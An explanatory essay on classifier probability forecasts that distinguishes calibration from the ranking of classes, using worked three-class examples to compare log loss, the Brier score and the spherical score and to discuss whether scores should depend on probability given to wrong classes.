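# Calibration versus ranking in classifier outputs: how a forecast can give the true class the right probability and still misorder the other classes

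## How can two forecasts agree on the true class and rank it differently?

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into a fixed list of classes, such as spam and not spam for emails, or sun, rain and snow for tomorrow's weather. Many classifiers give every class a probability, and people who use these probabilities care about their calibration and ranking. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies over many examples. For instance, it should rain on about 30% of the days that were given a 30% chance of rain. Ranking is the order of the classes by probability, usually with the most probable first.

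For a single forecast over two classes, treating calibration and ranking as one property does little harm. With three or more classes, however, a classifier can give the correct class the right probability and still rank a wrong class above it. It can also rank the correct class first and misorder the others.

### From a list of probabilities to one answer

In the University of Groningen lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) distinguishes a point-wise output, such as "dog", from a distribution output, which covers all the possible answers. A probability forecast is a distribution output for one example, and it gives each class a number between 0 and 1. In the multi-class setting, where exactly one class can be correct, these numbers sum to one, so a class can gain probability only if another loses some. This constraint does not apply to a multi-label classifier,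 which may tag one photograph as both "dog" and "beach".

The label is the recorded answer for an example. The class it names is the true class, and the other classes are competitors. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, write a label as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the true class, so with three classes, an example of the first class has the label (1, 0, 0). This makes a label look like a forecast made with complete certainty, which is convenient for scoring but a little misleading, because people usually supply the labels and, as Valdenegro-Toro points out, they sometimes disagree about an example or make mistakes. A label also gives no information about the competitors except that none of them is the recorded answer.

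The usual way to get a single answer from a forecast is to pick the class with the highest probability. A weather forecast of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for sun, rain and snow becomes the prediction "sun". If the probabilities can be trusted, no other rule is right more often, because "sun" will be right half the time and either alternative less often. In their survey *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) add that the rule should change when some mistakes are worse than others. In a two-class problem where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the probability needed for a positive answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the forecast stays the same.

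### One probability, two places

Take three classes A, B and C, and suppose that the true class is A. Here are two forecasts, with A listed first:

U = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30)

V = (0.40, 0.55, 0.05)

Forecasts U and V both give the true class, A, a probability of 0.40, but they distribute the remaining 0.60 differently. U splits it evenly between the other classes, so A ranks first and the classifier correctly answers A. V gives 0.55 to class B, so A ranks second and the classifier wrongly answers B.

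The same thing happens on multiple-choice tests for language models. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, describe a model that puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct option of a four-option question. If the model spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly, even though the correct option still has a probability of 0.4.

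The true class ranks first exactly when its probability p exceeds that of its largest competitor. The competitors share the remaining 1 − p, so with c classes in all, the largest has at least the average share, (1 − p)/(c − 1), and at most all of 1 − p. With three classes and p = 0.40, the largest competitor can have anything from 0.30 to 0.60. It is at the bottom of that range in U, the most favorable case for the true class, and close to the top in V.

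With two classes, the true class has only one competitor, which gets exactly 1 − p. Two forecasts that give the true class the same probability p therefore agree completely, and both rank it first whenever p is above one half. Much of the everyday intuition about probabilities comes from yes-or-no questions like the chance of rain, and it fails with three or more classes because forecasts can then divide the remaining 1 − p differently among the competitors.

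### How far the probability fixes the rank

The rank of the true class is its position when the classes stand in order of probability, with 1 for the highest. Its probability p does not settle the rank, but it does limit it. The derivation takes two lines:

If the true class has probability p and rank r, then r classes, including the true class, each have probability at least p, so their probabilities sum to at least r × p.

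All the probabilities sum to 1, so r × p ≤ 1, and therefore r ≤ 1/p.

If p is above 1/2, the true class must rank first, because its rank is at most 1/p, which is below 2. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about test questions, where the answer must be right if the correct option has a probability above 0.5. If p is below 1/c, where c is the number of classes, the true class cannot rank first. If it did, no class would have a probability above p, so the c probabilities would add up to at most c × p, which is less than 1.

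For p = 0.4 the bound is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the true class ranks first or second, and U and V show that both occur. For p = 0.1 the bound is 10, which is much weaker. With twenty classes, a true class at 0.1 can rank first if the other nineteen have about 0.047 each. It can rank ninth if eight others have 0.11 each and the remaining eleven share the last 0.02. It can rank tenth only if ten classes, including the true one, have 0.1 each and ties count against the true class. With three classes, 0.1 is below 1/3, so the true class ranks second or third and the classifier's top choice must be wrong.

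The table below gives every rank that is open to the true class, with ties counted in its favour.

| Probability of the true class | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes | 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 9 |

When the true class's probability p is between 1/c and 1/2, where c is the number of classes, p alone doesn't determine whether that class ranks first. This range widens as classes are added. It runs from 0.33 to 0.50 with three classes and covers nearly everything below 0.50 with a thousand.

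 The number of classes also caps the rank, so with three classes even a probability of 0.1 can sink no lower than third.

These inequalities also appear outside machine learning. *How to measure the optimality of word or gesture order* (2026), a mathematical study of word order in language, proves that the largest of m probabilities is at least 1/m. It presents this alongside Debowski's "harmonic bound", by which the i-th largest probability is at most 1/i. The harmonic bound is equivalent to the bound on rank, so a class ranked fourth has a probability of at most 1/4.

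The bound is useful when a system shows several candidates instead of one. Sawada, Kaneko and Sagi (2020), in *Trade-offs in Top-k Classification Accuracies on Losses for Deep Learning*, define the top-k prediction as the set of the k classes with the largest outputs, and count an error only when the true class is missing from that set. Since r ≤ 1/p, a true class with probability above 1/(k + 1) must be in the set. However many classes there are, a probability above 1/3 guarantees a place in the top two, and a probability above 1/6 guarantees a place in the top five. V is therefore an error for k = 1 but correct for k = 2.

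### Three orderings that share a name

"Ranking" can mean the place of the true class, which is where U and V differ. It can also mean the order among the competitors, and a second pair of forecasts isolates that meaning. The true class A again comes first in the list:

W = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25)

W′ = (0.40, 0.25, 0.35)

Both forecasts give A a probability of 0.40 and rank it first, so both predict the correct class. The next-highest probability is 0.35 in both. The only difference is that B and C have swapped places.

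| Forecast | A (true) | B | C | Predicted class | Rank of A | Order of the competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | A | 1 | B and C tie |
| V | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | B | 2 | B above C |
| W | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A | 1 | B above C |
| W′ | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | A | 1 | C above B |

A label of A cannot show whether W or W′ was better, because it gives no information about how B compares with C. Comparing them requires many similar examples. If B occurs more often than C among those examples, W had the competitors in the right order. A shortlist of two does not help either, because it contains A and B under W and A and C under W′, and both count as correct. Under U, the competitors tie. Sawada and colleagues note that equal outputs make the sorting ambiguous, so the second class on a shortlist drawn from U depends on an arbitrary rule in the software.

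The swap can still matter to someone acting on the forecast. Suppose the classes are causes of chest pain, with A a strained muscle, B acid reflux and C a heart attack. Both forecasts make a strained muscle the most likely cause, but W puts the chance of a heart attack at 25% and W′ puts it at 35%, so a doctor might reasonably order different tests. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that in safety-critical settings, the right action may depend on less likely outcomes with severe consequences.

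The third meaning of ranking is an ordering of examples by their score for one class. A spam filter may sort a thousand emails from most to least suspicious, and a hospital may sort patients by their risk of one disease. Prati and Johari picture a classifier's output as a grid with a row for each example and a column for each class. Sorting examples compares the entries in one column, whereas the rank of the true class depends on the entries in one row.

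Their worked example shows that scores can rank examples perfectly for one label and still rank the labels poorly within an example. It has four examples, one per row, and three labels, A, B and C, one per column. More than one label may apply to an example, so the scores in a row need not sum to one. Label B applies to the first, third and fourth examples, which have B scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, but not to the second, which has 0.1. The ranking within the B column is perfect because every example with label B has a higher score than the one without it. The ranking within rows is poor. In the third example, B is the only correct label but has the lowest score, 0.2, compared with 0.8 for A and 0.7 for C.

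A company might also rank examples by each forecast's top probability, for instance to send the least confident predictions to a human checker. Suppose U and V are forecasts for two different photographs, both of class A. The photographs tie when sorted by their probability for A, but sorting by top probability puts V ahead, 0.55 to 0.40, even though V's top class is wrong and U's is right.

Label ranking is a separate task in which the outcome itself is an order. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who prefers rock to pop and pop to classical. A forecast spreads its probability over the six possible orders of the three genres, and one can then observe which order the person has. In ordinary classification, each label names only one class, so the ranking exists only in the forecast and in how often each class occurs over many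 examples.

### Why calibration needs many forecasts

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues quote the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, which used to explain on its website that an 80% chance of rain means it will rain where you are on about 80% of days with conditions like tomorrow's. If tomorrow stays dry, the forecast was not wrong, because it included a 20% chance of no rain. Testing the forecast requires many days with the same forecast.

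Calibration works the same way with more than two outcomes. Thies and colleagues take the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for sun, rain and snow. If a calibrated forecaster gives exactly that forecast on two hundred days, about a hundred should be sunny, sixty rainy and forty snowy. Definitions differ on whether the observed frequencies must match only the top probability, each class's probability separately, or all the probabilities at once.

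A 1920 table by Hallenbeck, reproduced by Silva Filho and colleagues, groups 123 rain forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts in the 20% to 29% band, or 23%, which falls within the band. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40% to 49% band, or 53%. Silva Filho and colleagues call this a slight underestimate, which is fair as a description, but with only 15 forecasts the gap could easily be chance. If the true chance of rain were 45%, we would expect 6.75 rainy days, give or take about 2, so 8 is not unusual. Even a perfect forecaster rarely matches the frequencies exactly in a small sample. Ten days with a true 40% chance of rain produce exactly four rainy days only about a quarter of the time.

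Calibration describes a classifier's forecasts as a collection, so U alone can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated. After a single day, the observed frequency of rain is either 0 or 1, and a forecast of 40%, or any other forecast short of certainty, matches neither.

A single forecast can still be close to or far from the true probabilities, provided that the example has them. Suppose that 40 of 100 annotators would label a blurry photograph A, 30 would label it B and 30 would label it C, and that the dataset keeps the label of one annotator chosen at random. The true probabilities are then (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). U matches them on every class. V matches them on A but is far off on B and C, and it ranks B above A even though more annotators would choose A. If the annotators had split 40, 35 and 25, W would be exact, and W′ would be right about A but put B and C in the wrong order.

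In practice a dataset usually has one label for each photograph, and nobody knows the split. If the recorded label is A, V ranks the true class second, but this does not show that V was a bad forecast. Suppose a classifier produces V for a hundred photographs, and 40 turn out to be A, 55 B and 5 C. V's probabilities match the frequencies for every class, and B is the best single guess for each photograph. For the 40 photographs of class A, that guess is wrong and V ranks the true class second, even though its probabilities are correct.

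## What do log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score do with the probability on the wrong classes?

Forecasts U and V differ only in how they divide a probability of 0.60 between the competitors. For a single forecast, log loss is the same for U and V, while the Brier score and the spherical score are both better for U. Over many examples, even log loss depends on how a forecast divides the remaining probability, because each competitor is sometimes the true class.

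### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the true class into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the number as a reward. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, most recent work treats it as a penalty. Scores are penalties here too, so lower is better, except for the spherical score, which is usually written as a reward.

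The theory of scoring rules is mostly about expected scores. A forecast's expected score is the average score it would get over many examples with the same true class probabilities. To calculate it, we multiply the forecast's score for each possible true class by that class's true probability and add up the results. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities themselves, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

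One simple rule that fails this test scores a forecast by the probability it gives the true class. *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement* (Shuford and Brown, 1974), a RAND report on tests in which students give a probability for each answer, considers a student who spreads 100 points over the possible answers and earns the points placed on the correct one. Suppose the student's honest probabilities for answers A, B and C are W = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). Spreading the points to match them earns 0.40 × 40 + 0.35 × 35 + 0.25 × 25 = 34.5 points on average. Putting all 100 on A earns 40 on average, so the student should do that, and the teacher learns no more than from an ordinary multiple-choice test.

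According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier, a meteorologist writing in 1950, was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit in this way. They credit a 1956 paper by McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition.

Gneiting and Raftery's example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper is the zero-one score, which is 1 if the class with the highest probability is the true class and 0 if it is not. If the true probabilities are W, forecasting W scores 0.40 on average, but so does every other forecast that gives A the highest probability, including (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The score is proper because no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities, but it is not strictly proper because other forecasts can do equally well. The average zero-one score over a dataset is the classifier's accuracy.

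### The three formulas

Write p for the probability that a forecast gives to the true class. The three rules are:

Log loss = −ln p

Brier score = (1 − p)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the competitors

Spherical score = p divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, including p²

All three are strictly proper.

Log loss is the natural logarithm of p with a minus sign, which makes the penalty positive because the logarithm is negative when p is below 1. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. A single forecast that gives the true class a probability of zero would make the average over a dataset infinite, so people usually set a floor for p. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from collections of decision trees, replaces any smaller value with 10⁻¹⁵ before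 taking the logarithm, which caps the penalty at about 34.5. Shuford and Brown suggest a floor of 0.01 for students, which caps the penalty at 4.6 but loses some accuracy in measuring very small probabilities.

The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the label over all classes. The label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so the gap is 1 − p for the true class, where p is its forecast probability, and the full forecast probability for each wrong class. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes this sum as the squared distance between the forecast and a forecast that is certain of the true class. The score runs from 0 to 2, and it reaches 2 when the forecast puts all its probability on one wrong class. Published scores are not always comparable, because some authors use other versions. With two classes, many count only the gap for one of them, which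 halves the score, as *RCProb* points out. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) leaves out a constant, so its Brier scores are lower by exactly 1 and can be negative.

The spherical score is the cosine of the angle between the forecast, drawn as an arrow with one coordinate per class, and the axis of the true class. It is 1 when the forecast is certain and right, and 0 when p, the probability on the true class, is 0. The score equals p divided by the length of the arrow. For a given nonzero p, the arrow is longer when the remaining probability is concentrated on one wrong class than when it is spread out, so the score is lower.

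Here are the scores of the four running examples, with A as the true class.

| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.916 | 0.540 | 0.686 |
| V = (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) | 0.916 | 0.665 | 0.587 |
| W = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.916 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
| W′ = (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) | 0.916 | 0.545 | 0.681 |

All four forecasts have the same log loss, −ln 0.40 = 0.916, because log loss uses only the probability of the true class. The Brier score of each forecast includes 0.60² = 0.36 for the true class. The wrong classes add 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 for U and 0.3025 + 0.0025 = 0.305 for V.

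Log loss still depends indirectly on the competitors. Many classifiers compute a positive weight for each class and then divide by the total to get probabilities. Raising a competitor's weight raises the total, which lowers p and increases log loss. Dawid and colleagues make this point when they note that you cannot compute the log score from weights known only up to a common factor. Weights of 4, 3 and 3 give U, and weights of 4, 5.5 and 0.5 give V. Both sets add up to 10, so log loss is the same. It changes only when the competitors' combined share changes.

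### How far the Brier score can move at a fixed probability

When the true class gets probability p, the wrong classes share the remaining 1 − p, and the Brier score adds up the squares of their shares. For a fixed total, this sum is smallest when the shares are equal and largest when one wrong class gets all of 1 − p. For example, if two wrong classes have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, moving 0.05 from the larger to the smaller lowers the sum of their squares from 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.185 to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Any move that brings two shares closer together while keeping their sum also lowers the sum of squares.

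With c classes there are c − 1 competitors. If each gets (1 − p)/(c − 1), their squares add up to (1 − p)²/(c − 1). If one gets everything, the sum is (1 − p)². Adding the (1 − p)² that comes from the true class gives the range:

lowest Brier score = (1 − p)² + (1 − p)²/(c − 1)

highest Brier score = 2(1 − p)²

With two classes, both ends of the range equal 2(1 − p)², so p alone determines the Brier score. With three classes and p = 0.40, the range runs from 0.54 to 0.72. U is at the bottom, and V, at 0.665, is about two thirds of the way up. Adding classes leaves the top of the range unchanged but lowers the bottom, to 0.48 with four classes and 0.3604 with a thousand. With a thousand classes and p = 0.40, one forecast can therefore have a Brier score almost twice as high as another.

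Among forecasts that give the true class the same probability p, the spherical score produces the same ranking as the Brier score. The spherical score is p divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, and that sum equals the Brier score minus 1 plus 2p. When p is fixed, a higher Brier score therefore means a lower spherical score, and both indicate a worse forecast. With three classes and p = 0.40, the spherical score ranges from 0.686, when the two wrong classes get 0.30 each, down to 0.555, when one of them gets the full 0.60.

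When two forecasts give the true class different probabilities, log loss and the Brier score can disagree about which forecast is better. Compare (0.45, 0.44, 0.11) with (0.44, 0.28, 0.28), where the true class is listed first and has the highest probability in both. Log loss slightly favors the first forecast, at 0.799 against 0.821. The Brier score favors the second, at 0.470 against 0.508, because that forecast spreads the remaining probability evenly. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that all proper rules rank the true probabilities first in the long run, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

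### Why only the logarithm can ignore the competitors

A scoring rule is local if it depends only on the true class and the probability the forecast gave it. Log loss is local, but the Brier and spherical scores are not. With three or more classes, log loss is essentially the only proper local rule. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) credits this theorem to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill and gives a short proof.

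Let f(x) be the penalty when the forecast gives the true class probability x, and suppose f has a slope, f′(x), at every x between 0 and 1. Let the true probabilities of A and B be a and b, so the third class has probability 1 − a − b.

1. Start from the honest forecast and move a tiny amount of probability, h, from B to A. The expected penalty changes by about h × (a f′(a) − b f′(b)), because A is the true class in a share a of cases and B in a share b.

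2. If the rule is proper, the honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty, so a tiny move in either direction must leave it flat. Hence a f′(a) = b f′(b).

3. This holds for any positive a and b that add up to less than 1. For two larger numbers, such as 0.7 and 0.8, pick a small third number, such as 0.1, and compare each of them with it. So x f′(x) has the same value for every x between 0 and 1.

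4. Call that value −λ. Then f′(x) = −λ/x, and the only functions with this slope are −λ ln x plus a constant.

Step 3 of the proof needs a third class. With only two classes, a and b must add up to 1, so the condition only connects the slope at each x with the slope at 1 − x, such as 0.3 with 0.7. Many functions satisfy it, including (1 − x)², which is half the two-class Brier score.

With three classes, the theorem rules out making the Brier score local by keeping only the (1 − p)² for the true class and dropping the terms for the other classes. The shortened rule rewards exaggeration. If the true probabilities are W, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.4325 under this rule. The forecast (0.466, 0.389, 0.145), which moves probability from the least likely class to the other two, has a lower one, 0.4275. The full Brier score also includes the squared probabilities of the other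 classes, and these make the honest forecast the best one. Its expected penalty is 0.655, compared with 0.672 for the exaggerated forecast.

Assuming that f has a slope everywhere leaves open the possibility that some jagged local rule is also proper. McCutcheon rules this out, assuming only that the penalty falls strictly as x rises, that it is zero at x = 1, and that the honest forecast is always strictly best. Under these assumptions, moving a finite amount of probability between two classes in the honest forecast must make the expected penalty worse. This limits how fast f can change near one point by how fast it changes near another, and McCutcheon shows that these limits force f to have a slope everywhere between 0 and 1. Steps 1 to 4 then apply.

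The two-class case is different here too. McCutcheon gives a two-class rule that is strictly proper but has jumps. If x is the probability given to the true class, the penalty is (1 − x)² when x is above 2/3, with an extra 1 when x is between 1/3 and 2/3 and an extra 3 when x is below 1/3. Despite the jumps, a forecaster never gains by misreporting. If the true probability of one class is 0.2, an honest forecast incurs the extra 3 in 20% of cases, which is 0.6 on average, while a forecast between 1/3 and 2/3 always incurs the extra 1.

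"Essentially" is needed because the score can be rescaled or have constants added. Dawid and colleagues state the theorem in the form a(x) − λ ln pₓ, where x is now the true class, pₓ is its probability, λ is a positive number and a(x) is a constant that may differ between classes. Adding a(x) changes the scores but not the comparison between two forecasts on the same examples, since both get the same addition. Changing λ changes the units. For example, base-2 logarithms give the penalty in bits and turn 0.916 into 1.32.

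Shuford and Brown use a version of the same rule in which students earn points. With three possible answers, a student who gives each a probability of one third earns 0. A student who is certain of the correct answer earns about 24 points, and one who gives it 0.01, the lowest probability allowed, earns about −76. If A is correct, students who answer U, V, W or W′ all earn about 4 points.

The theorem shows that a proper score must either be logarithmic or depend on the probabilities given to the wrong classes. It does not show whether a score should depend on them, and people disagree about that.

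### W and W′ on a single label

Forecasts W and W′ have identical scores in every column of the table. Log loss depends only on the probability of the true class. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong classes, but only through the sum of their squares, which is the same whether B has 0.35 and C has 0.25 or the other way round.

Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule symmetric if relabeling the classes in both the forecast and the outcome leaves the score unchanged. All three rules are symmetric. Swapping the names of B and C turns W into W′ and leaves the true class as A, so every symmetric rule gives the two forecasts the same score when the label is A.

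Strictly proper rules can also be asymmetric. For example, the Brier score stays strictly proper if we give each class its own positive weight. Suppose we count the squared gap for C twice. When A is the true class, W then scores 0.36 + 0.1225 + 2 × 0.0625 = 0.6075, and W′ scores 0.36 + 0.0625 + 2 × 0.1225 = 0.6675. The scores differ only because W′ puts more probability on C, the class we chose to weight more heavily. If we doubled the weight on B instead, W would score worse.

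### What misordering costs over many examples

Even a symmetric rule can distinguish W from W′ when the label is B or C. Suppose W gives the true probabilities for a kind of photograph, so that 40 of every 100 are A, 35 are B and 25 are C. One classifier forecasts W for all of them and another forecasts W′.

| True class | Share of photographs | Log loss of W | Log loss of W′ | Brier score of W | Brier score of W′ |
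|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| B | 35% | 1.050 | 1.386 | 0.645 | 0.845 |
| C | 25% | 1.386 | 1.050 | 0.845 | 0.645 |
| Average | | 1.081 | 1.114 | 0.655 | 0.675 |

The two classifiers tie on the photographs of class A. The log loss of W′ is 0.336 higher than that of W on every B and 0.336 lower on every C. There are more Bs than Cs, so W′ is worse by 0.10 × ln 1.4 = 0.034 on average, where 0.10 is the gap between the shares of B and C, and 1.4 is 0.35/0.25. The Brier score of W′ is worse by 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The spherical score, for which higher is better, averages 0.587 for W and 0.570 for W′.

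Gneiting and Raftery give general formulas for these gaps under both rules. For the Brier score, the gap in expected score is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, which here is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. For log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum, over all the classes, of the true probability times the logarithm of the true probability divided by the forecast probability. A contributes nothing because its forecast is exact, so the divergence is 0.35 ln 1.4 − 0.25 ln 1.4.

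If a forecast is right except that it swaps two classes with true probabilities a and b, the swap raises the expected log loss by (a − b) × ln(a/b) and the expected Brier score by 2(a − b)². Swapping two equally likely classes changes neither score, but the penalty grows quickly as their probabilities move apart. If the true probabilities were V, swapping 0.55 and 0.05 would add 1.20 to the expected log loss and 0.50 to the expected Brier score.

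The same calculation explains how the Brier score can be strictly proper even though it favors U over V when the label is A. V was exactly right for the hundred photographs from the previous section, of which 40 were class A, 55 class B and 5 class C. On the photographs of class A, V has the worse Brier score, 0.665 against 0.540. V does better on those of class B, 0.365 against 0.740, and worse on those of class C, 1.365 against 0.740. Over all hundred, V averages 0.535 and U averages 0.660. V also has the better average log loss, 0.845 against 1.089, even though U and V have the same log loss on every photograph of class A.

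If we reverse the roles, so that U gives the true probabilities and a classifier forecasts V, the expected Brier score is again 0.125 higher than it would be for a forecast of the true probabilities, because the distance between two forecasts is the same in both directions. The excess in expected log loss does depend on the direction. It is 0.244 when the truth is V and the forecast is U, and 0.356 when the truth is U and the forecast is V. The second figure is larger because V gives C a probability of only 0.05, so the classifier incurs a large log loss each time C occurs, which is 30% of the time under U.

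In a small dataset, chance can easily hide the penalty for swapping B and C in W. On one photograph, the scores of W and W′ differ by 0.336 in either direction or not at all, and the average gap is only a tenth of that. With either log loss or the Brier score, it takes about 240 photographs for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. With 40 photographs, W′ would get the better average nearly one time in five.

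## Should a score care how the remaining probability is spread?

When the label is A, forecasts U = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and V = (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) have the same log loss, but U has the better Brier score. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether a score should distinguish the two. Some want a score to be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred. Others think V is worse because it puts more than half of its probability on one wrong class. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so propriety is not a reason to prefer either one.

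### Arguments for counting only the true class

McCutcheon defends log loss with an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Either may be loaded. The possible outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy's forecast for them is (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) and Beatrice's is (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). They agree about the coin, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks it has an even chance. If the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. They have the same log loss, 0.357.

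Any forecast over three classes can be split this way into the probability of A and the probability of B if the answer is not A. The second number is 50% in U and 92% in V (0.55 out of 0.60). A photograph labeled A tests only the first number. Photographs labeled B or C also test the second, and the average log loss includes them, which is why W′ had a worse average than W over many photographs.

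McCutcheon also argues from evidential support. An observation supports one theory over another when the first theory gave it the higher probability, and it seems reasonable that the better-supported theory should get the better score. If A occurs, two theories that both gave A a probability of 0.40 have equal support, however they divided the other 0.60, and only a local score always gives them equal scores.

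Log loss is also easy to interpret, because with base-2 logarithms it is the number of bits of information the forecaster still had to learn. McCutcheon explains this with a guessing game. To find a number between 1 and 1024, you can first ask whether it is above 512. Either answer doubles the probability you give to the correct number, which gives you one bit of information, so ten such questions are enough. In the same way, someone who gave rain a probability of 0.25 learns two bits when it rains, because that probability doubles twice to reach 1.

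*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) uses this reading to compare forecasters. If one forecaster's average log loss is one bit lower than another's, the first typically gave the outcomes twice as much probability. The log loss gap between W and W′ was 0.034 nats, or 0.049 bits, so W typically gave the labels about 3.4% more probability. The corresponding Brier gap of 0.02 is harder to interpret because it is the difference in average squared distance from the true probabilities, which Du points out people almost never know.

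Du also mentions a betting interpretation. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from W′, and a gambler bets all their money, dividing it among the classes in proportion to W. The gambler breaks even when the label is A, gains 40% when it is B and loses 29% when it is C. Over many bets, the money grows at a rate equal to W's advantage in log loss. When A occurs, only the stake on A pays out, so the division of the rest makes no difference.

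Unlike this bet, many decisions depend on how the remaining probability is spread. In the chest-pain example, a doctor might order a heart scan whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 30%. For a patient with a strained muscle, W leads to no scan and W′ leads to an unnecessary one, even though both give the true cause the same probability. Du accepts that someone who can put a value on the consequences can use those values instead of a score. Since people usually can't, Du recommends always including log loss in an evaluation.

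### Odd results from non-local scores

Non-local scores can also give a better grade to the forecast that gave less probability to what happened. Du's example uses a quantity that varies continuously, such as tomorrow's temperature. A forecast is then a curve, and its height at a given temperature, called the density, shows how concentrated the probability is there. According to Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, log loss calculated from the density is effectively the only proper local score for such forecasts too.

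One forecast, the cold one, is a bell curve centered on −3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other, the warm one, is centered on 3 with a standard deviation of 1. Du grades them with a continuous version of the Brier score, for which lower is again better:

score = the total of the squared density over all temperatures − 2 × the density at the temperature that occurred

The first part of the score does not depend on the outcome. It is 0.564 for the cold forecast, whose curve is narrow and tall, and 0.282 for the warm one. If the temperature turns out to be −4.5, the cold forecast has a density of about 0.009 there and the warm forecast has practically none. The cold forecast scores 0.546 and the warm one 0.282. The lower score is better, so the warm forecast does better even though the cold forecast's density is more than thirty billion times as high. The warm forecast also scores better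 at every temperature below about −4 and at temperatures between about −2 and −1.

With three classes, a forecast can get a better (lower) Brier score despite giving the true class less probability. When the first class is true, the forecast (0.10, 0.90, 0) scores 1.62, while (0, 0.50, 0.50) scores 1.50 even though it gives the true class zero probability.

These results have a reasonable defense. The cold forecast is much more specific than the warm one, and the first part of the score penalizes it for that. If the cold forecast is correct, temperatures fall in the two odd regions only about 6% of the time, and it scores much better than the warm forecast on the other days. The average over many days is therefore sound. The odd results matter more to someone who scores only a few outcomes or wants to know which forecast did better on one day.

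McCutcheon's example of rain in two cities shows another problem: squared error can rank two forecasters differently depending on how the outcomes are grouped. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and another gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. If we add the squared gaps for the two cities, the second forecaster scores better, 0.484 to 0.500. If we treat the four combinations of rain and no rain as four classes, the first scores better, 0.750 to 0.844. Log loss is 1.386 for the first forecaster and 1.322 for the second under both methods, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

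### Arguments for counting the other classes

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, starts from the aims of giving more probability to what is true and less to what is false. When the first class is true, the forecasts (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.50, 0.50) both fail completely on the first aim. The second forecast does better on the other aim because it does not give any false class a probability of 1. Dunn likens it to a person who is undecided between wrong answers, rather than one who firmly believes a particular wrong answer.

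The philosopher James Joyce proposed a condition with a similar effect, which McCutcheon discusses. If two different forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast halfway between them should be more accurate than either. U is halfway between W and W′, so when the label is A, this condition requires U to score better than both. It does under the Brier score (0.540 against 0.545), but under log loss all three tie.

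Joyce supports the condition by imagining a pill that randomly raises or lowers one of your probabilities by 0.01, which it seems unwise to take. McCutcheon agrees if the pill changes the probability of the class that occurs, and log loss penalizes such a pill. But if the pill only moves probability between the other classes, McCutcheon sees no harm in it. I would add that we need to know the label to tell which case applies. If the true probabilities are U, a pill that turns U into W or W′ raises the expected log loss by 0.008, so log loss still gives you a reason to refuse it before the label is known.

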